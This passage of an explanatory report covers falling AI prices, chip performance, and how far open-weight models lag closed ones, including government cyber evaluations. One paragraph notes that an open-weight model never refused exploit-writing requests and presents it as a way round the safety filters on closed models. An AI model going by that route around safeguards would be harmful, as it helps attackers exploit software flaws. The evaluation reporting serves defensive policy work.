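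Memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Asterisk reported in 2023 that peak operations per second had grown 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the bandwidth of standard memory had grown only 30-fold. AI chips use faster and much more expensive memory to narrow the gap.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index to account for these limits. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), it assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this workload, one GB300 can serve as many requests at once as eight H200s, a far larger advantage than its peak arithmetic speed suggests.

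How fast the world's AI hardware appears to grow depends heavily on the measure used. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined inference capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6x (90% interval 4.2x to 5.1x), while their combined peak performance in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6x. Most of the gap comes from Blackwell chips, which made up about half of the peak performance by mid-2026 but 73% of the inference capacity.

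Neither figure measures how much cheaper inference became, because capacity also grows when companies buy more chips. For example, Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year. If a dollar buys 1.49x as much computing power each year, spending must grow about 1.7x a year to account for the rest.

The ratio of the two growth figures, 4.6 to 2.6, is more useful for judging value. It means that each unit of peak performance could support 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If the chips an average dollar buys improved in the same proportion, their log rate for this work would be about 0.97 instead of 0.40. A 13x fall in AI prices would then be 2.6 times as fast as the improvement in hardware, and the fall in the market-wide index would be only half as fast.

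This is a rough calculation from an exceptional year. The move from the H200 to the GB300 raised inference capacity per chip eightfold, but Epoch expects Nvidia's next step, the VR200, to raise it only about 2.2x. The index is also a model of what the hardware could do, and in a test with the open-weight model Kimi K3, the GB300 processed only about half as much as predicted. If the H200 came closer to its predicted performance, the GB300's real advantage would be smaller than eightfold.

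### Electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing

Emberson and Roodman compare their 13x figure for AI with the rates for four other technologies. Pplware gives the rates and periods. The last column shows how long, on average, each technology's price took to fall as much as the price of AI falls in a year.

| Technology | Period | Yearly factor | Log rate | Time to fall 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
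| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05x | 0.05 | 54 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16x | 0.15 | 18 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51x | 0.41 | 6 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84x | 0.61 | 4 years |
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 2023–2026 | 13x | 2.56 | 1 year |

AI prices have fallen fastest, but DNA sequencing prices have fallen further in total. At these rates, sequencing became about two million times cheaper in 24 years, while AI became about 2,200 times cheaper in three.

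The researchers warn against treating the numbers as exact, because they have only three years of detailed data and several reasonable ways to average it. They also point out that the other series follow market prices of fairly uniform products, while the AI series combines varied services that keep changing. Roodman and Bye add that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Still, Emberson and Roodman consider it indisputable that the price has fallen very quickly.

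The ranking can stay the same despite fairly large errors in the estimated rates. The estimate of AI's log rate would have to be four times the true value for AI to only match the average for DNA sequencing. Even the slower rate for two-year-old scores, 1.55, is about two and a half times that average.

### What these comparisons leave out

A kilowatt-hour could do the same work in 1973 as in 1892. A correct answer to an exam question is a less reliable unit, because developers can train a cheap model for the exam and customers rarely want just an answer. Eurasia Review argues for measuring the cost of a problem that stays solved, including corrections and repeat requests. Suppose an AI answer costs $1 and checking it takes $4 of an employee's time. If the answer becomes 13x cheaper, the total falls by about 18%, from $5.00 to about $4.08.

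Averages over long periods also hide fast early years. If a new technology gets 10x cheaper a year for three years and then 1.2x cheaper a year for another 21, its average over the 24 years is only 1.6x a year, although it began almost as fast as AI. Comparing AI's first few years with that average would exaggerate how unusual AI is. AI chips show the same problem on a smaller scale. A study that ended in mid-2024 would have found that their performance per dollar grew 6% a year instead of 49%.

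One remedy is to compare technologies at the same age. Bond's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does this for electricity, computer memory and ChatGPT, showing each price as a percentage of its starting level. However, its "year 0" is the first year with data, which may be long after the technology was introduced. If prices fell fastest in the missing years, the older technology's price decline will look slower than it was.

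The end dates can matter too. Tom's Hardware points out that the electricity series stops in 1973, before the recent growth of solar power, and the computing series stops in 2001. The missing years probably matter less for computing, because AI chips have improved at nearly the same rate since 2023.

Chips are part of the cost of AI, so the 13x already includes some of the improvement in hardware. Multiplying 13x by the chips' 1.49x to get a combined gain of 19x would count that improvement twice. If providers passed on all of the gain in performance per dollar, it would account for 0.40 of the 2.56, or about 16%. The remaining 2.16, a factor of 8.7 a year, would have to come from better models, more efficient software, shorter answers and thinner profit margins. With the rough hardware rate of 0.97 for agent work, the remainder would be only 4.9x a year.

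Some of that remainder may reflect investors covering AI companies' losses. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objects that these companies have been able to sell at a loss while developing the technology, and suspects that the curve would be much flatter if those losses were included. As with the MIT results, a growing subsidy could plausibly explain only part of the fall, but AI's lead would then be smaller in a comparison of production costs. The chip trend is also based on prices, which would have fallen more slowly than production costs if Nvidia's profit margin grew.

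### A test of "super-Moore" prices

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* tests whether token prices fall faster than Moore's law, using 62 prices of well-known models from 2020 to 2026. It divides the models into three tiers, mainly by input price: economy (under $0.50 per million tokens), mid ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (over $5). It fits an exponential trend to the prices in each tier and calls the decline "super-Moore" if prices halve in less than two years.

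| Tier | Halving time | Log rate | Variation explained by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1.10 years | 0.63 | 19% |
| Mid | 1.55 years | 0.45 | 31% |
| Flagship | 3.59 years | 0.19 | 3% |

Economy and mid-tier prices pass the paper's test, but flagship prices do not. The paper attributes the flagship result to reasoning models, whose tokens cost 31.5 times as much as other models' on average. That average is unstable because the quarterly ratio ranges from about 0.5 to 83. The ratio was lowest when DeepSeek-R1 entered at $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1.

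The two-year benchmark is a doubling time for transistors, so it isn't the best standard for prices. Compared with the rate of 0.40 for AI chips, economy prices fell 1.6 times as fast, mid-tier prices 1.1 times as fast and flagship prices half as fast. The paper reports that the intervals for the economy and mid tiers exclude zero, which shows that prices fell. To show a "super-Moore" decline, the intervals would also have to exclude the Moore's law rate of 0.35.

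Defining tiers by price is a more basic problem. A model that becomes cheap enough moves to a lower tier, so a tier can't show the full fall in the cost of a given ability. The paper's mid-tier example starts with GPT-4 at $30 and ends with GPT-4.1 at $2, but $30 is well inside the flagship range, and the fitted mid-tier curve starts higher still, at about $61. The tiers therefore seem to combine price with a judgement about each model's place in the market, and the trends aren't adjusted for quality.

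The paper also finds that prices began falling faster in May 2024, around the time GPT-4o launched and DeepSeek started a price war. It tested every possible date and chose the one with the strongest break, but its p-value of 0.005 was calculated as if the date had been chosen in advance, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Its estimate that hardware contributed −0.9% of the fall in costs is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues, who put the share at 15% to 21%. One possible reason is that a chip's price can rise while the cost of the work it does falls, as happened between the P100 and the GB300. If so, the paper's software estimate includes the missing hardware gain.

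### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to measure both technologies the same way. If the AI price is the lowest price for reaching a given score, the hardware price should be the lowest price for running the same workload. If the hardware figure averages over everything customers bought, the AI figure should too, weighted by spending. Both should cover the same months, or the same years after launch if the question is whether AI is unusual for a young technology. Both should also use the same kind of price and treat inflation the same way. Anyone who wants to isolate progress in software has to subtract the contribution of hardware.

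No published pair of series meets all these conditions, but the market-wide figures for 2025 come fairly close. Epoch AI's quarterly data imply that chip performance per dollar rose about 1.8x between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, a log rate of 0.59. Zhu's index of AI prices fell by 0.81 in log terms in the eleven months before its decline stopped in January 2026, or about 0.88 a year. On these figures, AI prices fell about 1.5 times as fast as chips improved. The two series don't fully match, because the chip average weights each product by spending while Zhu's index counts every listing equally. The chip figure also uses peak operations, and a measure of inference performance might show that hardware improved faster than AI prices fell.

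## How long open and small models take to catch up

Falling prices help people who are content to pay for access to a developer's model. People who want to run a model on their own computers, change it, or keep it after its developer withdraws it need an open-weight model, and have to wait until one is good enough. Estimates of that wait range from about two months to about a year. Much of the disagreement, as with prices, comes from differences in method.

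### Counting the months

The usual method measures how long open-weight models took to match closed ones at each of several scores, and averages the delays. Here is a hypothetical market in December of year 2:

| Score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | January, year 1 | July, year 1 | 6 months |
| 60 | July, year 1 | March, year 2 | 8 months |
| 70 | January, year 2 | None yet | 11 months so far |
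| 80 | July, year 2 | None yet | 5 months so far |

Open-weight models took an average of seven months to match the two lower scores. Seven months is too short an estimate for all four scores, because no open-weight model has matched the score of 70 after 11 months. The slowest catch-ups are the most likely to be unfinished, so leaving them out makes the average lag too short.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which counts each unfinished case for as long as they observed it. In the example, three of the scores had been available for at least six months. Open-weight models matched one of them at six months, which leaves two-thirds unmatched. The other two had been available for at least eight months, and open-weight models matched one of those at eight months, which halves the unmatched share to a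 third. The estimated median delay is therefore eight months, when the unmatched share first drops below half.

Another solution is to look backwards from a given day and work out how long ago the best closed model was no better than that day's best open-weight model. In December of year 2, the best open-weight model scores 60. The best closed model also scored 60 until January of that year, so the lag is 11 months, and nobody has to guess when an open-weight model will reach 70. But this method doesn't measure how long today's best closed model will keep its lead.

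The backward-looking lag also depends heavily on the day it is measured. In March, when the open-weight model with a score of 60 had just come out, the lag was only two months because the closed frontier had moved past 60 in January. But that model came out eight months after the first closed model with the same score. A study should therefore average the backward-looking lag over many days, and the result isn't directly comparable with an average of matching times.

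### The same gap can be a different lag

Suppose the best open-weight model is five ECI points behind the best closed one. On Epoch AI's trend since September 2024, the frontier gains 14 points a year, so a five-point gap is a lag of about four months (5/14 of a year). Models without long reasoning have gained only 6 points a year. If the whole frontier moved at that pace, the same gap would be a lag of ten months.

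When the frontier improves faster, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability. Open-weight models that stay four months behind are 2 points behind when the frontier gains 6 points a year and 4.7 points behind when it gains 14.

### Epoch's estimates since 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. According to TIME, the researchers compared both benchmark scores and the amount of computation used for training. A year later, Epoch AI used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead and found an average lag of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

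The difference is partly due to the periods the studies cover. An open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, and that one long delay has a large effect on the result of a study that ends in 2024. Two months after DeepSeek-V2, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI rates as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a month old and the best closed model. The 2025 study includes more of these short delays.

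The two studies also measured different things. TIME noted that training computation is an imperfect guide to ability. The 2025 study counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores is too small to be statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2 had an ECI of 125 and GPT-4 had 126, so even the 14-month lag would have been longer under a stricter rule.

Epoch's 2025 estimate of the average lag is too short because it covers only the scores that both open and closed models had reached. At the time, the best open-weight model with an ECI score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.6. The average therefore left out the delays in matching OpenAI's o3, which had scored 144.2 in April, and GPT-5, which had scored 150 in August.

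Epoch warned that missing data, by contrast, probably made the current gap look larger than it was, because several newer open-weight models did not yet have enough test results to be rated. Its later data support this. In the May 2026 edition of the index, an open-weight Qwen3 model from July 2025 scores 145.8, only 1.5 points below o3, which came out three months earlier.

For 2026, Epoch AI switched to looking backwards from each day between 1 January and 28 May. It found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. The lag is slightly longer than the earlier estimate of three months, but this is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the method changed.

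How Epoch treats near-ties matters more than the change from three months to four. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 149.94, and GPT-5 scored 150.00. If GLM-5.1 counts as still behind, the lag is eight months, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025. If the two count as equal, the lag is about five months, because GPT-5 stayed at or near the top of the index until November. Some allowance for ties is sensible, since the scores have an error of several points and the gap is only 0.06.

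Epoch's allowance for uncertainty is generous, however. Epoch redraws its benchmark results at random many times and recalculates the index each time. An open-weight model counts as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This makes it easier for a model with few test results to count as level, because its score is very uncertain. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Six months also fits the gap in ability better, because gaining 8 points at 14 points a year takes just under seven months.

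The measured lag also depends on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the best closed model at the time scored 60. The blogger Haselhorst charted open-weight lags with the ECI and got a noticeably different curve from one based on the Artificial Analysis index.

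### Models that fit on a home computer

Some models that anyone can download are too large to run on a consumer graphics card. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, it needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, while a top consumer card has 24 or 32. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes at the same precision, so it fits on such a card with room for the text it is processing.

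In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's list of its work on the subject up to late October 2026, includes no update.

Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would take up about 17.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. It scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3, so on a strict count the small model was at least ten months behind. That is compatible with "a year or less", but it is only one model, and its score has an uncertainty interval of more than ten points. The hosted version may also differ from the downloadable one, and storing the parameters at four bits can reduce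 accuracy.

Li found that models of a given size have hardly improved at recalling obscure facts, so home users will probably face a longer lag there.

### Cyber tasks

Governments are particularly interested in how soon open-weight models can carry out cyberattacks, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of the lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Through most of 2025, the institute's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

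The estimate comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each covering a single skill, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. They range from problems for a data analyst with little security knowledge to problems for someone with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

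The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where the model has to complete a chain of 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its day at cyber tasks. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, above the top of the headline range. AISI gives these simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them.

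The open-weight models were also cheaper than the closed models they matched. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

AISI warns against inferring the lag in other abilities from these results, and it doesn't treat them as a forecast. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen, and neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched them. Epoch AI, which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index, found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models keep improving at their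 earlier pace, they will take about seven months longer than usual to match it. An average lag based only on completed catch-ups won't include this delay until an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview.

In October 2026, Epoch AI used its cyber index to estimate a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. This is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so comparing their estimates doesn't show that the lag has grown.

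A lag based on average scores can also miss important differences in what models can do. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat GLM-5.2 by 32% to 24% on a test of writing exploits, programs that use a security flaw. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts to achieve the test's most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it in 20 of 41 attempts on average. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the best closed models.

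### Reasons to expect a longer lag

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has compared what developers report with what it finds on its own tests. According to DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, included some that are not public, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind. These are some of the scores:

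| Test | Questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 91% | 90% |
| Mock AIME 2025 | Public | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Mostly private | 63% | 46% |

The simplest explanation is that open-weight developers train more heavily for well-known public tests, which is also why Epoch thinks its four-month estimate may be too short. But the table doesn't prove this, because V4 Pro does badly on the cyber test even though that test is public. The two tests where V4 Pro comes closest to Opus 4.6 or beats it are also nearly saturated, so they would show only a small difference between the models even if nobody had trained for them.

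Z.ai placed the programming ability of its model GLM-5.2 roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model much weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Overall, GLM-5.2 was comparable to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

The same two models therefore have very different lags depending on who measures them and how:

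| Measure | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | 2 months or less (programming) | 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | – |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | 4 months | – |
| CAISI, all subjects | 6 months | 8 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |

A lag of six to eight months in general ability seems more believable than one of three or four, because the organisations that found it had no model to sell and used some tests that developers could not train for. Epoch AI found a similar lag of about seven months for open-weight models on another unfamiliar test, which asks about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. But that test has only 60 photographs, and it mostly covers a period of very fast progress, when closed models' scores rose from 28%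 to 80% in ten months.

Unreleased models make the true lag longer still. All these studies compare only models that people can use or test, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best ones for safety or commercial reasons. Epoch AI's data, for example, list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no ECI score. If a company uses a model internally for three months before anyone else can test it, the lag behind what that company can do is three months longer than the published one. Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, so the lag between the two groups' best models grows only by the difference between their release delays.

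### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

An open-weight model can improve after its release because anyone can keep training it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 132.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when it came out in December 2024. The company's update the following March scored 136.2, although Epoch AI's estimate of the training computation stayed the same. That gain of nearly four points equals about three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Outsiders can do the same kind of work, but they need good data, skill and a lot of hardware, and they usually want a model that is better at one job. Fine-tuning is therefore more likely to shorten the lag for a particular task than for general ability.

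Testers may also get lower scores from an open-weight model than it is capable of. AISI made no special effort to tune its setup for the models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Mistakes in running a model could also lower its scores, so CAISI hosted the model itself and checked that it could reproduce some of the developer's results. These effects are probably too small to reduce an eight-month lag to two months.

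For cyberattacks, open-weight models may be less far behind in practice than test results suggest. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safety filters switched off, but the versions sold to the public have them on. The open-weight GLM-5.2 never refused a request in CAISI's test of writing exploits. For a user whose requests the filters block, a weaker open-weight model may therefore be the most capable one available.

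## Models of who gains access and when

Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within about four to eight months. Someone with a small budget would have to wait years to train a comparable model from scratch. Simple mathematical models explain this difference and address the harder question of whether developers with less money will eventually catch up with the leaders or fall further behind.

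### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start with what happens to the money a developer spends on training. Hardware prices determine how much computation the money buys, and algorithms determine how good a model the computation produces:

- performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, which lowers the cost of reaching a given performance so that more developers can reach it (the access effect), and lets a given budget produce a better model (the performance effect).

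For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is the access effect. The performance effect is that $1,000 went about 200 times as far in 2021 as in 2017.

The performance effect helps everyone, including the largest investors. Suppose a new capability appears once a model passes some level of performance. The developer with the largest budget reaches that level first, followed by medium-sized companies and eventually by individuals. By the time an individual can train such a model, the leader has a much better one. Large investors therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

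This lead disappears if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so larger budgets have brought almost no improvement since, and developers with smaller budgets have caught up. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, even a tiny advantage can remain valuable.

### How long it takes to catch up

The model leads to a simple formula for the delay. Suppose the leader spends R times as much as a follower, and a dollar buys G times as much effective compute each year. The follower can match the leader's current model after T years, when G^T = R. Taking logarithms gives:

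- T = ln R / ln G

If hardware improves 1.49x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, ln G is 0.40 + 1.10 = 1.50. For a follower with a thousandth of the leader's budget, ln R is 6.91, so T is about 4.6 years. T would be 3.1 years with a hundredth of the budget and 9.2 years with a millionth. Each tenfold decrease in the follower's share of the leader's budget adds about a year and a half.

The delay depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers know only roughly. The follower with a thousandth of the budget waits 6.3 years if the rate is 2x a year, and 2.6 years if it is 10x. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model of fixed capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. That would make the delay five years.

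### Growing budgets, secret methods and borrowed models

Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that all developers benefit equally from better efficiency, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions is true, and the authors later relax each one.

Leading developers have raised their budgets quickly. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. This growth lengthens a follower's wait to match later models, but not the wait to match today's best. If the leader's budget grows 3.5x a year and the follower's stays the same, the delay grows by ln 3.5 / ln G, or 0.84 years, every year. The follower needs 4.6 years to match this year's best model, 5.4 years to match next year's, and 8.8 years to match the best model five years from now.

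Efficiency gains don't reach everyone equally either. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Some leading companies also design their own chips and can use them earlier and more cheaply than outsiders. If a follower's algorithms were always a year behind the leader's, the wait in the example would grow by about nine months, to 5.3 years.

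Dropping the assumption that people use only models they trained themselves makes by far the biggest difference. Anyone can rent a leading model on the day its developer starts selling access, though the developer can monitor users and cut them off. Open-weight models reach the same level later, but when one does, everyone can download it on the same day, whatever their training budget. A sophisticated group might also steal a closed model's weights. Kembery points out that downloading or copying a model takes far less computation than training one from scratch.

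This is why the observed lags are so much shorter than 4.6 years. If open-weight developers worked from scratch, a seven-month lag would mean that they spent about 40% as much on training as the leaders. Some may spend nearly that much, but they can also catch up with less by training on the leaders' outputs. Once the weights are released, a hobbyist with a millionth of the budget can use the model after the same lag.

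The short lags therefore depend on companies continuing to publish strong models. If they stopped, people who wanted their own copy of a new model would have to train it, and the wait would again depend on their budget. The formula is also more relevant to a capability that a leader keeps private, because outsiders can't rent the model or learn from its outputs.

### Why small budgets might catch up

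A follower can be years behind and still have a model that is almost as good, if the best models have nearly stopped improving. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that something like this will happen. They use "meek" to describe models with small, fixed budgets.

Their argument uses training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They assume that it follows this equation:

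- loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the effective training compute, in operations. The 1.7 is the unavoidable part of the loss. Each doubling of C removes about 10% of the rest, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

In their main example, two developers start with $1,000 each, which buys 10^20 operations. For both of them, hardware improves 1.4x a year and algorithms improve 2.8x. One developer keeps spending $1,000 on each new model, while the other multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9x a year for the first developer and 14x for the second. Putting these numbers into the equation gives:

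| Year | Larger budget | Avoidable loss, small budget | Avoidable loss, large budget | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.0355 | 0.0018 | 0.034 | 19 |

The difference in loss grows at first and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps widening. If effective compute grows by a factor of a for the small developer and b for the large one, and α is the exponent of 0.155, the difference peaks after:

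- peak time = ln(ln b / ln a) / (α × ln(b/a))

In this example that is 3.3 years. The small developer catches up only because it also benefits from progress in hardware and algorithms. Without that progress, its avoidable loss would stay at 0.85, and the difference would keep growing towards 0.85.

People who only want to run a model catch up even faster in this analysis. Gundlach and colleagues assume that running costs fall 9x a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's 2025 price study. A fixed budget can then run a model nine times larger each year. Training a model that size takes about 81 times as much computation, because the training text has to grow along with the model. The computation used to train the leading models grows only 5x a year, so people with a fixed budget can soon afford to run the best one. This assumes that answers stay the same length, but reasoning models have made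 them much longer.

The evidence for convergence so far is mixed. Among models sold for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, moved much closer to the best score at any price. When the researchers compared models by their number of parameters, a rough proxy for training cost, the gap seemed to stay constant or even widen. They consider the data too sparse to draw a conclusion.

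The timing is also uncertain. With an older estimate of how loss falls with computation, the gap peaks after about ten years instead of three. A bigger problem is that the equation describes models learning to imitate a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and AI-generated training data can teach models things that the text doesn't contain, and the authors don't know whether their result holds for models trained in these ways. Small differences in loss can also matter a lot. For example, very little text depends on arithmetic, so a model that learns to add correctly may hardly improve its average loss.

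### Which measures converge

The last column of the table points to the opposite conclusion. After ten years the two developers' losses differ by only 0.09, but the small developer's avoidable loss is seven times the large developer's, and that ratio never stops growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with the original paper, examines when the difference matters and when the ratio does.

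If a model's chance of making a mistake at each step of a task is proportional to its avoidable loss, and the small developer's model fails on 1% of steps, then the large developer's fails on about 0.14%. Most users would never notice this difference on a single step. But on a long task where every step has to succeed, the small developer's model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and the large developer's about 500.

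Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers shrinks to zero in the long run, even though one developer's effective compute grows exponentially faster. Otherwise they call it "mighty". For a measure P and starting compute C₀, meekness means that for any growth factors b > a > 1:

- P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) approaches 0 as t grows

Any measure that has an upper limit and never falls as compute increases is meek, because both developers eventually approach the same limit and neither can stay far ahead. A measure without an upper limit is meek if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and its growth is reasonably regular.

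| How performance depends on compute C | Example | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches a limit | Text prediction, percentage scores on benchmarks | Shrinks to zero |
| log log C | The boundary case | Stays constant |
| log C | Reliability, counted in factors of ten | Grows steadily |
| C to a positive power | Time horizon | Grows exponentially |

The same data can produce both outcomes. Fogelson and colleagues take METR's earlier trend, in which the 50% time horizon doubles every seven months. They imagine a developer whose budget stays constant from the release of GPT-4, while the leader's grows 3x a year. With their estimates of progress in hardware and algorithms, the small developer moves along the same trend at 55% of the leader's speed. Their formulas give these results:

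| Years after GPT-4 | Time horizon, leader | Time horizon, small budget | Success on a one-hour task, leader | Success on a one-hour task, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

After ten years, the small developer performs almost as well on one-hour tasks, but its time horizon is about 200 times shorter. The authors describe the numbers as stylised estimates, and METR's recent trends are faster, but the contrast between the two measures doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

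Which measure to use depends on what people want from an AI model. A programmer who checks the model's work every hour mostly cares how often it completes an hour's work correctly, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. A company that wants to hand over a whole project will keep benefiting from a longer time horizon. Similarly, a cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a larger computer is no better for that purpose, though it may still beat the phone.

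These results describe the very long run, which limits their use for planning. Even on one-hour tasks, the gap in the example is above 25 percentage points in both year 3 and year 5. The leader also can't keep tripling its budget every year, since a $100 million training run would grow to $5.9 trillion after ten years. If its spending levels off, its lead in years stops growing too.

### Time to prepare for a dangerous capability

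If the largest investors discover dangerous capabilities first, only a few organisations will have them for a time. Pilz and colleagues call this the critical period, and *Meek Models* calls it a "governance window". During this period, developers can test what a model can do and warn governments, which can prepare for many more people having the same capabilities. For example, a company whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws could help fix those flaws before weaker models become able to exploit them. Governments could require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, so that knowing how to make a pathogen isn't enough to produce one.

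The catch-up formula can be used to estimate roughly how long this period lasts if outsiders have to train their own models. Spending ten times as much adds about a year and a half to a leader's head start. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that heavy investment by a safety-conscious developer could leave more time for safety research, though it would also let a small group accumulate power. If the leader pauses while efficiency keeps improving, its lead shrinks. After one year, any developer with at least 22% of the leader's budget could match the paused model, and after two years 5% would be enough.

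Publishing a model's weights ends the period immediately, which is why Pilz and colleagues want developers to give only vetted researchers access to the weights of the most capable models. For cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, so defenders may have months rather than years to prepare. That may be enough time to fix many software flaws, but new laws usually take longer. There is even less time if a developer doesn't notice right away what its model can do.

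More time helps only if a defence exists. A leading developer can run a better model than an attacker can, and more copies of it, which should help find and fix software flaws. But even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of such capabilities from the start.

### Can controls on a few developers last?

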